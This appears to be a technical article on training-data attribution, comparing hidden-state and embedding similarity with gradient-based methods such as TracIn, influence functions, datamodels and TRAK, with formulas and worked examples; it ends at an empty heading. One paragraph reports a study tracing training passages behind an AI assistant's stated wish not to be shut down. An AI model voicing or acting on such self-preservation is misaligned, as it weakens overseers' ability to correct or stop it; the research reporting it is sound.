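# Representation and embedding similarity as baselines for training-data attribution

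## Training-data attribution and the idea of using similarity

Training-data attribution scores the examples in a model's training set by how much each contributed to something the model does, such as an answer, a classification or an error. Researchers use the scores to explain predictions, to find mislabelled or deliberately poisoned data, and to choose data for further training. The methods differ by orders of magnitude in how much computation they need. One of the methods that need the least ranks training examples by their similarity to the case in question, measured by the closeness of the vectors a neural network computes for each.

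Suppose a user asks a language model whether a dog with a sore leg can have ibuprofen, and the model answers that ibuprofen is toxic to dogs and the user should call a vet. The training data include a forum post whose writer gave ibuprofen to a dog with a sore leg and says the dog was fine. They also include a recipe for rye bread and a veterinary note warning that common anti-inflammatory drugs cause ulcers and kidney failure in canines. The note never uses the words "dog", "ibuprofen" or "leg".

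A search by wording would rank the forum post first, but that post contradicts what the model said, and anyone looking for the source of the warning would sooner pick the veterinary note. Calling a document "responsible" for the answer could mean that it resembles the exchange, that training on it pushed the model towards the answer, or that a model trained without it would have answered differently. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) stresses that an example's effect is always relative to a stated perspective, and that existing estimators rest on different and sometimes unrelated definitions of it. The effect also depends on the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and the random seed.

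### Queries, scores and vectors

An attribution method takes a query and a training set and gives each training example a real-valued attribution score. The query is the input, output or prompt-response pair whose origin in the training data someone wants to trace. The model's behaviour on the query must also be expressed as a number, commonly the log-probability of the model's answer or the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Because training runs with different random seeds produce different models, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) defines the score as an example's importance to the average of that number over the randomness of training.

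A hidden state is the vector of activations that a model computes for an input, or for one token of it, at a given layer. An embedding, as the word is used here, is a vector from a separate encoder, a network whose purpose is to place related texts or images near one another. Two standard operations compare such vectors. The dot product multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and the cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

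$$a\cdot b=\sum_i a_i b_i,\qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The vector (1, 2) has a dot product of 10 with both (2, 4) and (10, 0). Its cosine similarity with (2, 4) is 1, because the two vectors point in the same direction, while its cosine similarity with (10, 0) is about 0.45. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a training example cannot rank first merely because it has large activations.

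Representation similarity, or RepSim, scores training examples by comparing hidden states from the model under study. Embedding similarity instead compares vectors from a separate encoder, without using the model under study. The many variants differ in the layer, token or encoder they use, but they all compute a vector for the query and one for every training example, then sort the examples by similarity to the query.

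### Leave-one-out retraining

Counterfactual influence is the change in a model's behaviour that would follow from a stated change to its training data. The most direct way to measure it is leave-one-out retraining. One trains the model on the full dataset $D$, trains it again without the example $z$, and compares the two models on the query $q$:

$$\tau_{\mathrm{LOO}}(q,z)=f\big(q,\theta^\star(D\setminus\{z\})\big)-f\big(q,\theta^\star(D)\big)$$

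Here $\theta^\star(D)$ stands for the parameters that training on $D$ produces, and $f$ is the chosen measurement. If $f$ is the loss, a positive score means that removing $z$ raises the loss on the query, so $z$ was helping. The score should be positive for the veterinary note, negative for the forum post and close to zero for the recipe.

The method needs a new training run for every example. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained small image classifiers on half of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images, in 17 seconds each on a single GPU. Even at that speed, 50,000 runs would take almost ten days, and each would need repeating because results vary with the random seed. The procedure is impractical for a language model with billions of parameters and millions of training documents. Hammoudeh and Lowd also note that determining one example's exact effect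 on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

Leave-one-out scores also have a conceptual weakness when examples are duplicated. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that deleting one of several copies of an example is likely to change nothing, even though the copies together are influential. If a hundred websites carry the same veterinary note, each copy gets a score near zero, although together they may be the whole reason for the model's warning. A similarity score gives every copy the same high value. So when similarity and leave-one-out disagree, similarity is not always wrong, and removing groups of examples is a fairer comparison than removing them one at a time.

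### Four estimates of influence

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, follows the original training run instead of repeating it. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves the parameters a small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient of the current training example. To a first approximation, that step lowers the loss on the query by $\eta$ times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. TracIn adds up these products over $k$ saved copies of the model, or checkpoints:

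$$\mathrm{TracIn}(q,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i)$$

An example $z$ with a positive total is called a "proponent" because it reduced the loss on the query, and one with a negative total is called an "opponent". On a small network for handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues compared the approximate change in loss with the actual change at each training step and found a correlation of 0.978. The checkpoint version is rougher because it samples gradients at only a few points in training, which may reduce accuracy, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

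An influence function works from the finished model. Imagine lowering the weight of one training example by a tiny amount and letting the parameters settle at their new optimum. Calculus gives the resulting shift without any retraining, and hence the effect on the query:

$$\tau_{\mathrm{IF}}(q,z)=\nabla f(q,\theta^\star)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$$

This is again a product of two gradients, but with the inverse of the Hessian $H$ between them. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because parameters move easily along them. The Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so it has to be approximated for large models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*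 (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) does this for models of up to 52 billion parameters. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single optimum and that training reaches it, but neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions match retraining poorly in such networks, and interpret them as answers to a more local question about models close to the trained one.

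A datamodel takes the opposite course and pays for retraining in bulk. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, recorded the output of each on a given query image, and then fitted a linear function that predicts the output from the list of included images alone:

$$\hat f(q,S')=w_0+\sum_{z_i\in S'}w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of example $z_i$, and $S'$ is the subset used for training. The fit includes a penalty that drives most weights to zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on few training examples. Every query uses the same pool of networks, so the computation needed to train them is shared across queries. On new random subsets, the predictions correlated with the true outputs at above 0.99. The function contains no information about what the images look like, so anything it captures about similarity must come from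 the retraining results.

TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced, is a cheap estimate of what a datamodel would give. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. That turns the problem into logistic regression, a simple model for which statisticians have long had a good formula for leave-one-out effects. The gradients of the network's output take the place of the inputs, and a random projection shrinks each gradient from millions of entries to a manageable number. For a single model the scores are

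$$\tau(q)=\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

where $\phi(q)$ is the projected gradient for the query, $\Phi$ stacks the projected gradients of the training examples, and $Q$ is a diagonal matrix that holds, for each training example, one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. An example that the model already classifies with full confidence thus scores close to zero, however similar its gradient is. TRAK then averages over several models trained on random subsets and sets small scores to zero. In the experiments of Park and colleagues it came close to datamodels in accuracy at less than a hundredth of the computation, on average.

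Apart from the datamodel, these methods are a kind of similarity score, since each multiplies a vector for the query by a vector for the training example. They differ from RepSim in where the vectors come from. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) describes gradient methods as estimating the effect of including an example on a prediction, and representation methods as assuming that an example is influential if it lies close to that prediction in some feature space. The link between gradient scores and influence is derived from assumptions that may fail, while the link between similarity and influence is a hypothesis about how networks behave.

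### How similarity became the baseline

The similarity approach grew out of case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a system justifies a decision by retrieving similar past cases. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, applied the idea to models that do not reason from cases, such as neural networks and decision trees. Their network predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. To explain a prediction, the system compared the network's hidden-layer activations for the new patient with those for every patient in the training set, and returned the patients at the smallest Euclidean distance. Similarity therefore depends on how the trained network represents patients, so two patients can count as similar even if their charts differ.

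In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) discuss this work alongside a parallel effort at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, where researchers weighted the input features by their importance to the network and did not use the hidden layer. They also note that Caruana and colleagues gave no detailed results and reported no user trials. Their method was meant to help doctors understand a prediction, and it does not estimate what the network would have predicted if the retrieved patients had been missing from its training data.

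That difference in aim matters for the modern use of the method. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, or whether it reflects how the model reached its prediction, from its plausibility, or whether it convinces the user. Similar examples have an advantage in plausibility because people also decide by recalling earlier cases. The paper cites a report that users trusted predictions more when shown similar cases than when shown a list of contributing features. There is little evidence from users, though. Keane and Kenny found fewer than five adequate user tests among the papers they examined, and *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) argues that simply showing the nearest neighbour has shortcomings even as explanation.

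Similarity became the standard baseline at least as much because it is convenient. RepSim needs one forward pass through the model for each training example, with no retraining and no gradients. A hidden state typically has thousands of entries, while a gradient has millions or billions, so the vectors for a large dataset fit in an ordinary search index and can be reused for every later query. Embedding similarity does not require access to the model. The results also look right, since a query about dogs and ibuprofen returns documents about those topics. Park and colleagues grant that such heuristics often give "qualitatively compelling results", but in their experiments, which scored methods by how well they predict the outputs of retrained models, representation similarity made no meaningful counterfactual predictions.

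There is still some reason to expect similarity and influence to be related. Ilyas and colleagues found that the largest datamodel weights tend to belong to training images that resemble the query image, although the fitting procedure does not favour resemblance. The positive weights mostly belonged to similar images of the same class, and the negative weights to similar images of other classes. Similarity alone therefore did not determine whether an image helped or hurt, and the finding does not show that most similar images are influential.

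For text, how well similarity identifies influential training passages depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Grosse and colleagues looked for the passages that most influenced an AI assistant's stated wish not to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. In a 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the query but had a common theme of wanting to go on living or operating. One was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. A good encoder might find that scene even though a word search would miss it.

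A similarity score therefore works as attribution only if the examples it ranks highest are also the ones whose removal would change the model's behaviour. In the dog and ibuprofen example, it would have to rank the veterinary note above a forum post on the same subject that has the opposite effect.

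## How hidden-state and embedding similarity are computed

Whichever network supplies the vectors, one encodes the training set once, stores the vectors in an index, and then encodes each query with the same network, scores it against the stored vectors and ranks the results. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, write the score of a training example $z$ for a query $q$ as

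$$s(q,z)=\mathrm{Enc}(q)^{\top}\,\mathrm{Enc}(z)$$

where $\mathrm{Enc}$ is the model under study up to a chosen layer for RepSim, and the separate encoder for embedding similarity. Researchers usually score a group of examples by adding up the individual scores, so a hundred copies of the veterinary note count a hundred times, although the later copies may have changed the model very little.

With a few thousand training examples, the search is a single matrix multiplication, but a pretraining corpus needs more engineering. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe an index for Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. They divided the training text into about 11 billion passages and computed a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. At full precision, these vectors would take up about 45 terabytes.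 Their 808-gigabyte index groups the vectors into regions, searches only the regions nearest to the query, and compresses each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64.

Compression makes the search approximate. To measure the loss of accuracy, Madsen and colleagues searched for 1,000 passages that were already in the index and found the passage itself among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. An exact copy is easy to find, so the index may miss more of the true neighbours of a new query.

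### Choosing the layer

Attribution studies mostly use the hidden state of the last layer. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses the layer just before the output of a text classifier, and Schoenegger and Roth use the final layer of a language model. The model computes its output directly from this state, so the state must contain whatever information the prediction depends on.

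The last layer may also have lost distinctions that the task does not require. A network trained only to separate animals from vehicles can give a cat and a frog almost the same final vector. Earlier layers keep more detail about the input, but some of it may play no part in the prediction. In some of their tests, Hanawa and colleagues joined the states of all layers into one long vector, which keeps information from both early and late layers. This takes a lot of memory and computation for language models. Llama 2 with seven billion parameters has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, so the joined vector for a single token has 131,072 entries.

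Researchers who study how models represent different languages often use middle layers. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) compute cosine similarity at each layer in the middle half of the network and average the results.

### Choosing the tokens

A document of 500 tokens yields 500 hidden states per layer. Reducing them to one vector is called pooling. In most language models, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole text. Schoenegger and Roth use this state for their main hidden-state method, following Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), whose *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* included RepSim as a baseline that takes little compute. The model also predicts the next token from the last state, so this state may reflect how a text ends more than what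 it is about.

Mean pooling takes the average over all tokens. It is less sensitive to the ending, but it gives the first few tokens, whose states reflect hardly any context, the same weight as the rest. A position-weighted mean is a compromise. RDS+, a method for choosing training data from *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), computes it from the last-layer states $h_i$ of a text with $L$ tokens:

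$$\mathrm{Enc}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}$$

In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested a vector that summarises the model's attention weights instead of its hidden states. These weights determine how much each token's state draws on each of the others. By this measure, two documents are similar if they produce similar patterns of attention, whatever their subject.

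### Prompt, response or both

In a classifier, the hidden state depends only on the input. A picture of a cat has the same vector whether its training label is "cat" or "dog", so RepSim cannot detect a wrong label. In a language model, the response takes the place of the label, and because it is text, it can be encoded together with the prompt. Sun and colleagues define a training example as the prompt and response together. Madsen and colleagues instead use the model's output as the query, split it into passages, and run a separate search for each one.

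Including the model's answer in the query can change the ranking. If the query is only the question about the dog's sore leg, the forum post is a natural first result, since its writer had the same problem. Adding the answer brings in toxicity and the advice to call a vet, which should move the query closer to the veterinary note. With last-token pooling, the vector for the prompt alone is the hidden state used to predict the first word of the answer, while the vector for the prompt and answer together comes from the end of the completed answer.

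### Euclidean distance, dot product and cosine

Hanawa et al. and Pezeshkpour et al. both compare three ways of scoring the similarity of two vectors: the dot product, the cosine, and the negative squared Euclidean distance, which is higher for closer vectors.

The dot product is the cosine times the lengths, or norms, of both vectors. The query's norm is the same in every comparison, so the dot product ranks training examples by $\lVert z\rVert\cos(q,z)$. Take a query of norm 1. A training vector of norm 1 that points in exactly the same direction scores 1. A vector of norm 20 with a cosine of only 0.1 scores 2 and ranks above it. Hanawa and colleagues put this as a general condition. An example $z_j$ outranks $z_i$, however well $z_i$ matches the query, whenever

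$$\lVert z_i\rVert<\lVert z_j\rVert\cos(q,z_j)$$

In experiments on CIFAR-10, influence functions and the plain dot product of gradients selected only the few training images with very long gradient vectors, often regardless of class. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observed something similar in text, where training examples with high loss tended to fill the top ranks of influence functions for many different queries. The dot product of hidden states also scales with vector length, so training examples with long hidden-state vectors can rank high for many queries too.

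Cosine similarity removes the problem by dividing by the norms. For gradients, this may discard information about the size of an effect, because a longer gradient moves the parameters further. The length of a hidden state has no such direct connection to training. Euclidean distance also avoids the problem, because a vector much longer than the query is far from it in any direction. If all vectors have length 1, the squared distance equals $2-2\cos(q,z)$ and the three metrics produce the same ranking. Madsen and colleagues scale their vectors to length 1 before storing them, so that a fast dot-product search returns the cosine ranking.

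### Why all cosines can be high

Cosine similarity has a different weakness, which is that one large entry can dominate it. The vectors (100, 1, 2) and (100, 2, −1) have a cosine of 0.9995, but without the first entry their cosine would be zero. If every vector in a collection has the same large entry, every pair looks nearly identical, and the differences between texts appear only in the third or fourth decimal place.

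A single token can dominate a mean-pooled vector. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that plain mean pooling in causal language models gave cosine similarities of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs, because one token near the start had activations so large that they determined the average. The researchers therefore left the first token out of the mean.

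Mitra and Kumar analyse a more general form of the problem. Hidden states from one layer tend to point in a common direction, so two random states often have a cosine above 0.5. Mitra and Kumar model each token's state as a shared vector $\mu$ plus random noise. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the noise and leaves $\mu$ unchanged. For two unrelated texts with $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

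$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden state and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in each. The cosine rises with both lengths, although the texts have nothing in common. Mitra and Kumar ran a simulation with 4,096 dimensions, $\sigma=1$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert=10$, which makes $\rho$ about 41. With those values, a query of 100 tokens has an expected cosine of 0.37 with an unrelated text of 10 tokens and 0.83 with an unrelated text of 1,000 tokens. A search through documents of mixed length would therefore favour the long ones.

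The pattern also appears in real models. Mitra and Kumar used four language models for code to compare solutions to 164 programming problems in four languages. Earlier work had concluded that such models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way, but the ratio of the texts' lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in closeness to Python. In the general-purpose model Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variation in similarity between English and French sentences, and 33% for English and German. These experiments compared translations and did not test attribution, but a mean-pooled RepSim score uses the same calculation.

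Mitra and Kumar recommend centred kernel alignment, which compares whole matrices of token states. It requires the two texts to have matching token positions, which a query and an arbitrary training document lack. Attribution can instead use simpler corrections, such as subtracting the collection's average vector before taking cosines, or dividing documents into passages of similar length. A cosine of 0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical cosine between unrelated texts.

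### Separate encoders

A language model learns to predict the next token, and nothing in that objective requires the cosine between two hidden states to follow similarity of meaning. Developers of text encoders train for it directly, usually with a contrastive objective. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For a text $a$ with partner $b^+$, a common form of the loss is

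$$L=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(a,b^+)/t\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(\cos(a,b)/t\big)}$$

The sum runs over the partner and a set of other texts, and the small constant $t$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when $a$ moves closer to its partner and further from the other texts, so an encoder that gave every pair a high cosine would have a high loss.

Contrastive training may reduce the problem of uniformly high cosines. Mitra and Kumar tested CLIP, which was trained contrastively to match images with captions. Caption length explained less than 1% of the variation in similarity with mean pooling, but 21% with CLIP's standard method of using the vector at the end-of-text token. They attribute the 21% to a separate mechanism. The test covered only one model and 400 artificial captions, so it is limited evidence either way.

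Encoders vary greatly in size. GTE-Small, which Sun and colleagues use as a baseline, has 30 million parameters and produces vectors of 384 numbers. Schoenegger and Roth use two much larger encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, each with about eight billion parameters. They chose these encoders for their performance on MMTEB, a multilingual benchmark for text encoders that includes retrieval, classification and clustering. An encoder that ranks high on MMTEB is good at finding related texts, but it may not find the texts that influenced a model.

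Long documents need to be split into passages because a single vector for a whole document mixes its topics. For example, a query about ibuprofen may miss a web page on pet care that has only one paragraph on painkillers. Madsen and colleagues detect sentence boundaries and join consecutive sentences until a passage reaches 150 tokens for web text, or 256 for mathematics and code. Shorter passages give more precise matches, but they also enlarge the index and can separate a statement from its context, such as "this can be fatal" from the name of the drug.

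The scores do not depend on the model under study, whichever encoder is used. Suppose two developers train different models on the same corpus, and when asked the same question, one model warns against ibuprofen while the other recommends a dose. If the query contains only the question, the encoder returns the same list of documents for both models. If the query also includes each model's answer, the lists may differ, but only because the answers contain different words. The encoder would also give the same scores for an untrained network. Embedding similarity can therefore identify documents that might explain an answer, but it cannot show whether a given model learned anything from them.

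### The three tests of Hanawa and colleagues

RepSim uses vectors from the model itself, so its scores can depend on what the model learned. Hanawa and colleagues tested whether the scores do depend on this, and whether the training examples with the highest scores make reasonable explanations. They compared 14 scoring methods on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with models ranging from logistic regression to deep networks. In each of ten repetitions, they trained a model on part of the data, drew 500 test cases, and scored every training example for each test case.

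The model randomization test compares a method's ranking of training examples using the trained model with its ranking using a randomly initialised copy. The method passes if the correlation between the two rankings is near zero. If they are strongly correlated, the method is mostly measuring something other than what the model learned.

The identical class test checks whether the highest-ranked training example belongs to the class the model predicted. An explanation such as "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" fails the test. Hanawa and colleagues point to evidence that people stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make errors, and argue that a nonsensical explanation could have the same effect even when the prediction is right.

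The identical subclass test is harder. The researchers randomly assigned the original classes to two new groups and trained a model to tell only the groups apart. To pass the test, the highest-ranked training example had to share the test case's original class, which the model had never received as a label. The researchers used only test cases that the model predicted correctly, and first confirmed that their models captured the original classes to some extent.

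The scores below are average success rates across the experiments.

| Vector compared | Metric | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Euclidean | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Raw input | cosine | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Raw input | dot product | failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Last hidden layer | Euclidean | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last hidden layer | cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
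| Last hidden layer | dot product | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| All hidden layers | Euclidean | failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| All hidden layers | cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| All hidden layers | dot product | failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Gradient | cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Gradient | dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient, Hessian-weighted (influence function) | dot product | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
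| Gradient, Hessian-weighted (relative influence) | cosine | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient, Fisher-weighted (Fisher kernel) | dot product | passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |

The choice of metric makes a large difference. For the last hidden layer, replacing the dot product with cosine similarity raises the class score from 0.579 to 0.888 and the subclass score from 0.284 to 0.636. Dividing out the norms raises the class score of influence functions from 0.372 to 0.779, although the underlying gradients are the same. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity score almost equally on the last layer, as one would expect if excessive norms cause the dot product's lower scores.

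The choice of layers involves a trade-off. Last-layer cosine similarity is good at finding the right class, but its subclass score of 0.636 is barely above the 0.621 obtained by comparing raw inputs without the model. The last layer may have discarded much of what distinguishes members of the same group. Joining all layers raises the subclass score to 0.738, close to the best result, but the joined vectors failed the randomization test on particular datasets, with correlations above 0.7 on handwritten digits and on a table of vehicle measurements. A random network preserves some of the structure of its input, and the early layers probably contribute that structure to the joined vector.

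The randomization result also depends on the setting. Pezeshkpour and colleagues repeated the test with BERT, a language model they trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews and the logical relation between two sentences. The last-layer dot product, which failed in the original study, had correlations of 0.005 and −0.002, the closest to zero of any method.

Gradient cosine was the only method that did well on all three tests, largely because the gradient depends on the label as well as the input. Hanawa and colleagues recommend it for explanations by similar examples. Their tests measure model dependence and plausibility but never change the training data, so a method could pass all three without predicting the effect of removing its top example. Conversely, an unusual training image with a large gradient might alter predictions in many classes, and a method that correctly ranked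 it first would often fail the class test. The low scores of influence functions are therefore evidence that they provide less convincing explanations, but don't show how well they estimate influence.

### Computation and storage

Pezeshkpour and colleagues timed the methods on a graphics processor from 2015. An influence function over the top five layers of BERT took about five minutes per query, while similarity took less than 0.0001 seconds. For the 1,821 test sentences in their sentiment dataset, the influence function would take about six days and similarity under 0.2 seconds. The similarity time presumably covers only the comparison of stored vectors, because passing a sentence through BERT takes longer.

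The comparison with five layers overstates the practical gap in speed. An influence function restricted to the last linear layer took less than 0.01 seconds per query and ranked training examples much as the five-layer version did. Similarity is still about a hundred times faster. If the last layer has $p$ parameters, computing similarity takes time proportional to $p$, while accurately approximating the inverse Hessian takes time proportional to $p^2$. Storing the Hessian for all of BERT would require about 12 petabytes.

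For large training sets, the size of the vectors matters as much as the speed of the comparison. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a hidden state from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, has 896 entries, while the longest projected gradients have 18,432. At four bytes per entry, storing vectors for a million training examples takes 1.5 gigabytes with GTE-Small embeddings, 3.6 with hidden states and 74 with the longest projected gradients. The full gradients would need about two petabytes. Compressing hidden states need not harm the results. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports that hidden states of reduced dimension worked better than raw last-layer states for choosing training data.

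The other main computation is encoding the training set. A gradient requires a forward and a backward pass, which together take about three times as much compute as a forward pass alone. Small encoders save much more. Sun and colleagues built an attribution method on GTE-Small and found it about 80 times as efficient as a leading gradient method. A large encoder, however, can need more compute than the gradients. An encoder with eight billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, while computing a gradient in a model with half a billion parameters takes about 3 billion. The encoder's vectors remain valid for every model trained on the corpus, so the corpus needs encoding only once, whereas RepSim needs new vectors for each model, and for each checkpoint when tracking a model through training.

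### Retrieval without a causal claim

Pezeshkpour and colleagues state in a footnote that nothing guarantees that similarity reflects influence. Madsen and colleagues include the same reservation in their definition of attribution. Under the heading "Similarity not causation", they require only that the retrieved training passages have representations similar to that of the model's output. They make no claim about the effect of removing those passages and retraining the model. They explain that they could not use influence functions at their scale because the inverse Hessian would take too much computation.

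A claim about similarity is easier to defend than one about influence because, if the vectors come from the states the model uses for its predictions, a high score reflects the model's own geometry whether or not the passage had any effect in training. Madsen and colleagues also argue that retrieval particularly suits Steerling-8B. They trained it to route its predictions through a library of more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable names, so passages that share concepts should lie close together.

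The system Madsen and colleagues built does not quite meet their definition, because it ranks results by distances in the space of a separate encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, rather than in Steerling-8B's own. The encoder produced the 11 billion stored vectors, which are not directly comparable with Steerling-8B's hidden states. To search the index, the system averages the hidden states over a passage of output and passes the result through a small network that they trained to map it into the encoder's space.

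## What a similarity score leaves out compared with a gradient

RepSim compares hidden states, while gradient similarity compares loss gradients. In the last layer of a classifier, the dot product of two gradients equals the dot product of the two hidden states multiplied by a number that depends on the labels and the model's errors. That number can be large, close to zero or negative. RepSim omits it, so the two methods can rank the same training examples in very different orders.

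### The last layer of a classifier

The last layer multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce one output, or logit, per class. Softmax turns the logits into a vector of probabilities $p$. Let $y$ be the vector with a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, and its derivative with respect to the logits is $s=p-y$. This vector, the training signal, is negative for the true class and positive for the others, and it shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident of the right answer.

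Because the outputs are $Wh$, the chain rule gives the gradient for the last layer as

$$\nabla_W L=(p-y)\,h^{\top}=s\,h^{\top}$$

Each entry of this matrix is one entry of the training signal times one entry of the hidden state. The dot product of two such matrices multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the sum separates:

$$\big\langle \nabla_W L(q),\nabla_W L(z)\big\rangle=\sum_c\sum_j s_c(q)\,h_j(q)\,s_c(z)\,h_j(z)=\big(s(q)\cdot s(z)\big)\,\big(h(q)\cdot h(z)\big)$$

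RepSim with a dot product keeps only $h(q)\cdot h(z)$, which is equivalent to setting the product of the training signals to 1 for every training example.

Hanawa and colleagues used the cosine version of this equation to explain why gradient cosine did so well at finding examples of the right class. If the query and the training example have the same label, their training signals have matching signs in every entry, so the product cannot be negative. If the labels differ, the product is often negative, but not always. Suppose a model mistakes both a cat and a dog for a frog, with probabilities of 0.1 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.8 for frog for each image. The product of the training signals is then +0.46, because training on the dog lowers the "frog" output, which also helps with the cat.

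Hanawa and colleagues also tested the cosine similarity of the training signals alone. It did no better than chance at finding examples of the right subclass. The training signals depend on the labels and the errors, so finer similarities between examples of the same class have to come from the hidden states.

### A worked example

An invented model has two classes, 0 and 1, and hidden states $h$ with two entries. The logistic function converts its single output $w\cdot h$, where $w=(2,-2)$, into the probability of label 1, so the training signal is a single number. The query has hidden state (1, 0.5) and label 1. Its output is 1, which gives label 1 a probability of 0.731 and the query a signal of 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. A, B and C are three examples from a larger training set.

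| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (4, 2) | (1, 1.5) | (2, 1.1) |
| Label | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model's probability for label 1 | 0.982 | 0.269 | 0.858 |
| Training signal | −0.018 | −0.731 | +0.858 |
| Cosine with the query | 1.000 | 0.868 | 0.999 |
| Dot product with the query | 5.00 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Product of gradients | +0.024 | +0.344 | −0.589 |

The last row is the product of the query's signal, the training signal and the dot product. For B this is (−0.269) × (−0.731) × 1.75 = 0.344. A positive score means a small gradient step on the training example lowers the loss on the query. For a step of size 0.1 on B, the score predicts that the query's loss will fall by 0.034, and it actually falls by 0.033.

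Both versions of RepSim rank A first, C second and B last. But a gradient step on A has almost no effect, because the model already classifies A correctly with 98% confidence. C has nearly the same direction as the query but the opposite label, so training on it makes the model less likely to get the query right. B helps the most, because the model currently gets it wrong.

Gradient cosine would not have put B first either. With a single output it can restore only the sign, so its scores are 1.000 for A, 0.868 for B and −0.999 for C. Dividing by the length of A's gradient discards how small that gradient is. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) derive a related score from the change in the query's loss when a parameter update lowers the training example's loss by a fixed amount. In the worked example, the query's loss falls by 3.74 for each unit A's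 loss falls, but by only 0.198 for each unit B's loss falls. A comes first by this measure because lowering its loss any further takes a large change in the weights.

The scores also depend on which checkpoint the gradients come from. At the start of training, with $w=(0,0)$ and the same hidden states, the model gives every example a probability of 0.5. The gradient products are then +1.25 for A, +0.44 for B and −0.64 for C. A may therefore have contributed more than B to the model's ability to classify the query, even though further training on A would have little effect. TracIn can include this early contribution in A's score because it also uses gradients from earlier checkpoints.

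In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) describe a gradient product taken from the finished model as measuring the model's sensitivity to an example during further training, rather than the example's contribution to the original training. They compared eight gradient-based methods with actual further training on tabular, image and text data. Plain gradient products sometimes matched the results closely, but the match worsened as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never as accurate as gradient products at their best. Adding the signals that a similarity score leaves out therefore gives a first approximation, valid for a short stretch of further training.

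### Deeper layers and longer texts

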